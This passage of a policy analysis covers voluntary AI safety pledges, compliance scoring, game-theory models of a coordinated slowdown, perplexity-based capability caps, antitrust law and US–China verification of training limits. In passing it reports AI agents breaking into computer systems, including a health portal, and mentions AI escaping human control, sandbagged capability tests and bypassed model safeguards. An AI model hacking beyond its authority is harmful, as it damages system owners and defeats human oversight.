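It might also hope that American forces would be weaker while they replaced Claude. The Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days, and changing software during a war can cause delays and mistakes. Any such weakness would have been temporary, and OpenAI's deal made it less likely to last long.

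The dispute also gives other governments reason to discount any AI company's promise about military use, even a sincere one. Anthropic kept its promise at considerable expense, but the Pentagon remained free to look for the same capability elsewhere. A foreign government that wanted assurances about American autonomous weapons would therefore have to get them from the US government.

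## Pledges made jointly by AI companies

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. If all the leading companies had promised to refuse, the Pentagon would have had no alternative supplier. A joint promise can therefore achieve more than a single company's if every serious competitor signs it and the signatories believe one another.

AI companies have signed three joint pledges to governments since 2023, and all three required little that a company would find hard to do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proposed that all frontier developers slow down together, which would require much more of them.

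### Three promises to governments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, according to techyes' *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, with some outside help, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. They also promised to share information about risks and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted that the commitments were non-binding and covered only future models more capable than those already available.

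A company that released a frontier model without any outside testing would have broken the commitments. But they didn't define how much testing was enough, and no one was responsible for checking. They also included no general promise to withhold models from release, so a company could test a model, find it dangerous, report this and release it anyway without clearly breaching them.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, included a non-deployment pledge. The 16 original signatories came from several continents and included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its models. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the companies had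 promised that in extreme cases they would "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated".

The Seoul pledge covered both non-expansion and non-deployment, but each company chose its own risk thresholds. A company that set them high enough, or raised them later, would never have to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its scaling policy and no longer promises to stop when a close rival continues without safeguards. The Seoul text has no exception for rivals, so critics could call the revision a breach. Anthropic could answer that the text left the thresholds to each signatory. The signatories had appointed nobody to settle such a dispute.

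In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused one signatory, Google, of breaching its commitments. They complained in an open letter that Google had released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that March but had not published details of its safety tests until weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and it faced no formal penalty.

The third promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dates from 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had signed both earlier promises.

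The accord calls for four "layers of controls and audits" at each company. The company must monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an independent outsider assess it, and make a board committee responsible for the whole arrangement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a further requirement that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That clause responds to the summer's break-ins by AI agents.

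An outsider can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor and set up a board committee, but will find it harder to judge whether its controls are "robust", as the accord requires. The companies choose their own auditors, and the accord doesn't specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. The accord also sets no capability level at which a company would have to stop, so a developer could satisfy all four layers while training new models as fast as it could build data centres.

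Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive their customers, so it might still pursue a company that lied about having an auditor. But Trump left the commission off his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

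Courts can also punish a company for the harm it causes by breaking a promise, even if they cannot enforce the promise itself. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit under a California computer fraud law over the Hugging Face break-in. That gives OpenAI a reason to control its agents whether or not it signed a pledge.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 at first, 16 by 2024 | 16 at first, including a Chinese company | 6, with President Trump |
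| Promise to hold back | None of any substance | Not to develop or deploy a model if its risks stay too high | None |
| Clearest breach | Releasing a frontier model with no outside testing | Publishing no framework, or passing one's own threshold without safeguards | Having no external auditor or board committee |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | Each company, with help from outsiders if it wants it | An auditor the company chooses |
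| Penalty | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity, and perhaps action for deceiving customers |

### What the compliance scores measure

Researchers have scored companies on the first two promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. They gave credit only for publicly disclosed actions. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent.

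The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, which matters because withholding a dangerous model does not protect people if someone can steal it. The average score was 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the other five averaged about 54 per cent. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights, because companies with good security have reason not to describe it. But rivals and governments cannot rely on precautions they know nothing about.

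*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of the frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit, none of them from Zhipu, against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would still have scored only 52 per cent.

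The companies had promised to publish a framework, and a company could do that and still score 8 per cent against such a demanding standard, so these low scores are not evidence of widespread breaches. However, one of the weakest items bears directly on the Seoul promise. Hardly any company had specified the capabilities that would make it pause development, and without that, no one, including the company, can tell when the promise not to develop a model takes effect.

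High scores would also need careful interpretation. Some scholars had noticed that states keep most of their treaties without being forced to, and inferred that enforcement matters little and that most breaches come from unclear wording or a lack of means. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, replied that states may comply so often because they sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. The paper defined the *depth* of an agreement as how far it makes its members depart from what they would otherwise have done. The deeper an agreement is, the more a member usually gains by cheating, and the heavier the penalty has to be to deter cheating.

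Suppose a company would spend $100 million on testing a model even without a pledge, and that breaking a pledge would cost it $50 million in lost reputation. The company would have good reason to keep a pledge to spend $105 million, because breaking it would save only $5 million. But it would have a strong incentive to break a pledge to delay the model for six months if the delay would cost it $2 billion in sales. Keeping the first pledge would therefore be almost no evidence that the company would keep the second.

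The 2023 commitments look shallow by this standard. OpenAI let outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised such testing, so part of its high score reflects what it was doing anyway. The companies scored worst on securing model weights, which is expensive. This is consistent with the argument, although the companies' secrecy could also explain the low scores. The 2026 accord was shallow for Anthropic in particular, since the company had promised 17 days earlier to admit outside evaluators.

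Shallow agreements can still grow into deeper ones. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the accord "a start", and its text says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer contained no binding limits on chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added them two years later, along with trade restrictions on countries that stayed out. This also supports Downs and his co-authors, because the stricter limits came with a penalty. Something similar has begun with the Seoul frameworks. California now requires large developers to publish and follow one, with a small fine for violations.

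### Offers to slow down together

In *When AI Builds Itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to let leading laboratories slow or pause frontier training together. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to slow or pause under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had done so. As in February, Anthropic argued that a laboratory stopping on its own would achieve much less.

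The offer got a cool reception, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). OpenAI had said two days earlier that elected governments should set the pace of AI, and Sam Altman had previously called Anthropic's approach to safety "fear-based marketing". The paper also points out that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares three days before the offer and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after it.

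Those releases didn't contradict the offer, because no rival had accepted it. But an observer can learn little from a conditional promise whose condition is never met. A company that sincerely wants a joint pause and one that only wants to look responsible can make the same offer, and both will carry on as before when nobody accepts it.

In his first essay on pacing, in September, Amodei set out three steps. Companies would give evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

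The second essay, published on 30 November, proposed a law requiring developers to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block unsafe ones, and evaluators would work inside each company. Developers would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reported that Amodei compared this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

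The wait could slow a developer's progress. Suppose a developer needs six months to build its next model, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If the developer uses every new model at once, the first four models take 6, 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months, or about 14.4 months in all. If it must wait three months before using each new model, it has to start each later project with an older one, and the four take 6, 5, 3.7 and 2.7 months, or about 17.3.

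On these assumptions, the law would add about three months of delay over the first four models, and more later, because the time between models could otherwise shrink towards zero. But research would still speed up, as Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objected when he told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The agency could address this by using its power to extend the wait, if it had the expertise and political support to do so.

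Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. They introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Amodei rejects a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely.

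### Perplexity as a common limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, that developers should agree on capability limits and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. One milestone he mentioned was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. He expects AI to help produce a rush of fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and doubts that monitoring will keep up.

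He would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. A model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it gives the two tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverses, √(2 × 8) = 4, so it was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, here ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

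Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI disclosed a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know which. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 40 per cent for GPT-4 and 47 per cent at 0.76, and would be about 50 per cent between 0.68 and 0.7.

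Such small differences separate very different models, so a limit would need precise measurement. Laboratories' own figures are not comparable enough for that, partly because laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the word "unbelievable" a probability of 1/8. If the first treats it as a single token, its log-perplexity on the word is ln 8, or 2.08. If the second splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its log-perplexity is ln 2, or 0.69, although the two models predicted the word equally well. Laboratories can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

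Differences in the test data are harder to remove. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Competitors cannot run their models on that code unless OpenAI shares it. If OpenAI published it, later models might train on it and score too well. A neutral body could keep a secret test set, but every laboratory would have to let that body test its unreleased models.

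Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable, a weakness Pachocki himself listed, according to Mint's *Explained*. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, so a company could stay under the limit and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity, and near that minimum a tiny improvement may bring a large jump in ability. For reasons like these, Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity.

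A cap on capabilities would give companies a reason to do badly on tests, where they usually want to do well. A developer could report a higher perplexity, which makes a model look weaker, by choosing test data unlike anything in the model's training. Inspectors would have to catch companies understating their models' abilities, but most existing tests were designed with overstatement in mind.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still called perplexity a good candidate and thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors. He also quoted a METR staff member who thought it a much better guide than computing power, because developers now make much of their progress by using computing power more efficiently. A company could therefore obey a cap on chips and still progress quickly.

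Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even a perfectly obedient AI could escape human control if it became so intelligent that nobody could follow its decisions. They therefore want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods and people's capabilities improved, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

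The two companies disagree mainly about who should decide. Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI's essay relies on standards agreed among laboratories and gives governments no specific role. The essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Reuters had found similar gaps in Pachocki's post. Amodei did welcome the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure.

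### When slowing down is the best choice

Altman and Brockman complained that a laboratory that slows down on its own cannot know whether the others are doing the same. A simple game illustrates the problem. Two companies each choose to slow down or to race. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. A company that slows down while the other races gets 0.

The result depends on what a company gains by racing while its rival slows down. If it gets 4, it should race whatever the rival does, because racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both slowed down. Promises don't help here, since each company would break its own even if it fully trusted the other.

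Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the racer fears an accident with a model it doesn't understand. This is an assurance game, in which each side would prefer to slow down if the other did. Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Slowing down is at least as good as racing when *p* is 0.5 or more.

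Companies may disagree about which of these games they are playing. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks today's language models are far from real self-improvement, and a developer that shares his view has little reason to value racing alone as low as 2. If Anthropic values racing alone at 2 and its rival values it at 4, the rival will race, and so will Anthropic if it understands this. Persuading competitors that the danger is real may therefore achieve more than persuading them that Anthropic is trustworthy.

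Public declarations are of limited help, even in the assurance game. A company that plans to race gets 2 if its rival slows down and 1 if its rival races, so it wants its rival to believe that everyone will slow down, just as a sincere company does. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. A statement that both sincere and insincere companies would make gives rivals no reason to change their estimate of *p*.

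A joint slowdown is harder to achieve with more competitors. If a company has four rivals that decide independently, and one rival racing is enough to spoil the slowdown, each must be about 84 per cent likely to slow down for there to be an even chance that all four do. Freedom Bunker reported that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, which does not suggest that it was slowing down.

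Evaluators working inside each company could change these payoffs by exposing a racer early. For example, they might detect a racer two-thirds of the time, quickly enough for the other company to resume at full speed, in which case both get 1. In the version where racing alone is worth 4, racing against a rival that had slowed down would then be worth (1/3 × 4) + (2/3 × 1) = 2 on average. Slowing down while the rival races would be worth 0.67 instead of 0, because the careful company usually finds out and catches up. Slowing down would become the better choice once *p* reaches 0.25.

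For this to work at all, the evaluators must detect more than a third of racers and be free to warn the competitor. Current arrangements don't give them that freedom. An evaluator inside OpenAI reports to OpenAI and, with its permission, to the public, but has no duty to tell Anthropic that a training run has begun. Companies also restrict evaluators' access to protect their secrets, much as states have refused arms inspectors.

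A law, by contrast, can make racing unattractive whatever the rival does. Suppose racing carries an expected penalty of 1.5. Racing then yields 2.5 if the rival slows down and −0.5 if it doesn't, while slowing down still yields 3 and 0 respectively. Slowing down is better in both cases, so neither company needs to trust the other.

| Version of the game | Racing while the rival slows | Slowing while the rival races | Both race | Slowing is best if the rival is |
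|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone pays 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | never enough to make it best |
| Fear of accidents | 2 | 0 | 1 | at least 50 per cent likely to slow |
| Racing alone pays 4, with evaluators | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | at least 25 per cent likely to slow |
| Racing alone pays 4, with a legal penalty | 2.5 | 0 | −0.5 | likely or unlikely to slow |

Any expected penalty above 1 would be enough in this game. If regulators caught only half of all racers, the fine would have to exceed 2. In practice, the fine would have to exceed the profit from being first with a new model, and California's maximum of $1 million is far below that. An agency that could block a model's training or release, as Amodei proposes, would remove much of the profit directly, without having to calculate the right fine.

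### Capture, China and antitrust law

Critics suspect that the companies asking for limits want to protect their own position. David Sacks, formerly the AI policy coordinator in Trump's White House, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would suppress cheaper open-source rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that only large laboratories can afford the lawyers such rules require, so these laboratories will write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

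A law aimed at frontier models would not affect most small companies, but it would make it harder for a new company to reach the frontier. Incumbents would benefit from that, but their warnings could still be true. In the assurance game, every participant gains more from a joint slowdown than from a race, so a company could be both sincere and self-interested.

Some safety researchers worry instead that regulation would restrain the large companies too little. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval might let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

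Anthropic's record in Washington is the best evidence so far of its motives. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that the company had backed exactly one federal bill, the October draft that would have overridden some state rules. According to Common Dreams, the draft would also have let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Bullock suggested a fair test of writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei has said that passing his proposals will be one of his top priorities. If he spends money and uses political favours to support a law that would also bind Anthropic, rivals will learn much more from that than from the essay.

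Chinese competitors raise a harder problem, because an American law wouldn't apply to them. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If so, a single wait of 60 to 90 days would usually use up at least about a sixth of that lead, and possibly over half. The actual loss would be smaller, since the developer would keep working with its older model. But it would recur with each new frontier model, and Chinese developers could use the time to catch up.

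Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, signed the same Seoul commitments as its American competitors, but this doesn't show that it would accept a limit that hurt its business. It has since released the weights of GLM-5.3 with safeguards that testers easily bypassed. Amodei relies on export controls to preserve the American lead while the American and Chinese governments talk about safety.

Antitrust law could also prevent a joint slowdown. The Sherman Act forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks like such a restraint. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the country's carmakers for conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. Acting for the sake of safety may not be a defence. An engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price,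 arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Agreeing on a shared method for testing models is fairly safe, and the accord's regular meetings are probably safe too if they stick to standards and best practices. Agreeing on a date before which nobody may train a larger model is much riskier. Each company may lawfully slow down on its own, but the assurance game makes it difficult for companies to slow down in parallel when they can't verify that the others are doing the same.

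OpenAI's plan for laboratories to agree on limits among themselves is therefore more exposed to antitrust law than Amodei's plan. A delay imposed by Congress would not be an agreement between competitors, and companies may lawfully lobby for it together. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from the Sherman Act. But when the companies signed the accord in September, Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse.

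## A verified limit on AI training between the United States and China

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so a limit that both governments enforced would cover much more of it than any company's pledge. Neither government has promised such a limit. Their agreements so far concern nuclear weapons, military decisions and warnings about accidents, and leave both free to train and deploy any model.

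### What the two governments have promised

In 2024 a large American delegation went to Switzerland for talks on the dangers of AI. The Chinese delegates dismissed fears of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American export controls on chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

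Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, still managed a joint position that November in Peru, where they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine, so the statement required little of them, and they arranged no inspections. An AI system could still interpret radar signals or recommend a target as long as a person gave the order. (The Los Angeles Times describes a broader agreement, to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether.)

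During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's name for AI. Negotiators had held the first round that month as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網.

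Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week later, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. An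 AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health portals.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second promise is narrower, since most military decisions are not major ones. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In the Chinese account,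 Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls more generally for AI to remain under human control. Like Baker's assurance to Gorbachev, the Shenzhen agreement is a spoken promise without an agreed scope.

Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said in a panel discussion reported by VOA that even the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows at present. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI, but that China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

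### The MIRI draft

In late 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a full draft of a much stronger agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI capabilities from advancing until developers can build superintelligence safely. The researchers think this could take decades, and they admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist yet.

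The draft forbids any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Existing models would stay in use, but many of them took more operations to train than the draft allows for new runs. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

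A rough calculation shows how strict these thresholds are. An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that in training. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 694,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at an illustrative rent of $2 an hour. The monitored range would begin with runs costing about $14,000, which many university laboratories can afford. Scher and colleagues defend the low thresholds on the grounds that nobody knows what scale is dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. By the time an agreement takes effect, better algorithms will also let a run of any given size produce a more capable model.

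To enforce the thresholds, the coalition would register AI chips and move them into monitored data centres. Outside those centres, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, an unmonitored group that size would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations, where the monitored range begins, and almost five years to reach 10²⁴, where the outright ban begins.

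The draft also restricts research. If scientists kept finding better algorithms, developers could train dangerous models with permitted amounts of computing, so the coalition would prohibit work that advances towards superintelligence or would help someone evade the checks. This part of the draft most resembles the Biological Weapons Convention, because an official would have to judge the purpose of the research. For example, a method that reduces the computing needed to train a translation model may do the same for a general-purpose model.

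An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. The coalition could respond to states that stayed out or cheated with export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, economic sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it would disrupt a project heading for superintelligence, possibly through sabotage or a military attack. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US–China deal without such global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before another country caught up, while an American pause without China would gain only about six months.

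These tools are much better suited to enforcement against a smaller country than against the United States or China. If American inspectors accused China of cheating, China would sit on the council that heard the complaint, and vice versa. In practice, each would have to rely on its own ability to retaliate or resume training. The draft therefore gives special support to the two countries' independent verification efforts.

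### Checks on chips, computing and people

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviewed ways the two governments could check each other, assuming that a wealthy state would be trying to cheat. It concluded that verification was probably feasible even at short notice, though most of the methods needed years of research first. Inspectors could make up for much of the missing technology if governments gave them enough physical access. As with missiles, more thorough checks also tend to reveal more sensitive information.

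| Check | Violation it can catch | Secret it may expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and supply records | Undeclared or smuggled chips | Total stock, suppliers and customers | Usable now, but weak for chips already sold |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared data centres | Little that rivals cannot already see | Usable now |
| On-site inspection | Chips leaving or joining a declared site | Building layout and military or commercial customers | Usable now, with access |
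| Location signals from chips | Chips moved elsewhere | A chip's general location | Needs stronger protection from tampering |
| Records of computation | A banned run among permitted jobs | Code, data and model designs | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Banned training on declared chips | Little, if the hardware is secure | Needs development and testing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Research plans and staff | Usable now |
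| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | The spying state's sources | Usable now, with uneven results |

A few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, using machines and memory from a few suppliers, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the production line. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. A complete count would be awkward for China because it would show Washington how well American export controls work and reveal any chips that Chinese buyers had smuggled in.

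Satellites and electricity records can reveal big sites. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A thousand chips draw 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could plausibly use. Power data also reveal little about what chips at a known site are doing, because an operator who wants to deceive inspectors can vary the load.

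Inspectors who visit a declared site can count its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Chips could also report their location. A server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away by optical cable. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, but if the owner extracts the key, another device can answer from the approved site while the chip works somewhere else.

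A data centre could keep a register of every job its chips ran and use it to show that too little capacity was left for a banned run. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can account for all but 200,000 of those hours. The missing hours would allow about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, less than a third of the banned amount, but four such months would be enough for a violation.

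Inspectors would also have to check that the register is accurate, which they could do by re-running a random sample of jobs and comparing the results. If 2 per cent of the entries were false, a sample of 100 would include at least one false entry about 87 per cent of the time. But the inspectors would need the code and data for each job they re-ran, and Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both governments trust with such secrets "a tall order".

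**Hardware guarantees.** A secure processor attached to each chip could do some of this work without showing inspectors the code. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips that chip can connect to. A surrounding case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Each government would still have to believe that the other's engineers had not found a way around it. The 2025 draft agreement starts with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips.

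Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal things that counting chips would miss, such as a banned line of research. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector, for example. Few researchers can advance the frontier of AI so far, so a government might still find it hard to move the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. However, whistleblowing would probably work better against the United States, where an engineer can go to a newspaper or a member of Congress. American negotiators would know that a Chinese engineer who did the equivalent would risk prison.

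Spies and intercepted messages can fill some of the gaps in verification, and a government can use them without the other's permission. They are less useful for proving a violation to anyone else, as the United States found when it accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with the 9M729 missile.

### Ordinary use that turns into training

The same chips can train AI models and run existing ones, so a limit on training alone must prevent one use while allowing the other. One way is to restrict the connections between chips. Thousands of chips training a model together must repeatedly exchange the adjustments each has calculated, while a chip answering questions only has to send out text.

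The adjustments to a model with 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes. Over a link that carries 10 megabytes a second, one exchange of them takes more than five and a half hours, and 10,000 exchanges would take over six years. But the same link can carry about ten million characters of text a second. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside, and think existing technology would need only minor changes.

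Researchers are already making this remedy less effective. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind reported a method, DiLoCo, that trained small language models with 500 times less communication. If the method worked as well on the model above, it would cut six years of exchanges to less than five days. A group of 128 H100s could also break the ban without an outside link by performing 10²⁴ operations in seven and a half months. Inspectors would therefore need both slow links and checks on what each group was computing.

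Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to distinguish training from ordinary use, because the model spends much of the training time producing answers, as it would for users, before the developer adjusts it based on those answers.

### Hidden chips and copied models

A government that has hidden nothing may still be unable to prove it, because inspectors cannot search a whole country. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a later MIRI paper, points out that some governments may stockpile AI chips when they expect a ban, and that governments may keep many chips at secret military sites and refuse to let a rival inspect them. If an honest government refuses inspections to protect its military secrets, a rival will find it hard to distinguish from a government that is hiding chips.

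A small error in the chip count can matter a great deal, so a worried rival would care more about how many chips inspectors had missed than how many they had tracked. Suppose a country has 5 million H100-equivalents and inspectors account for 98 per cent of them. The other 100,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, in about 29 days. The owner could spread them over 20 sites of 5,000 and link the sites for training.

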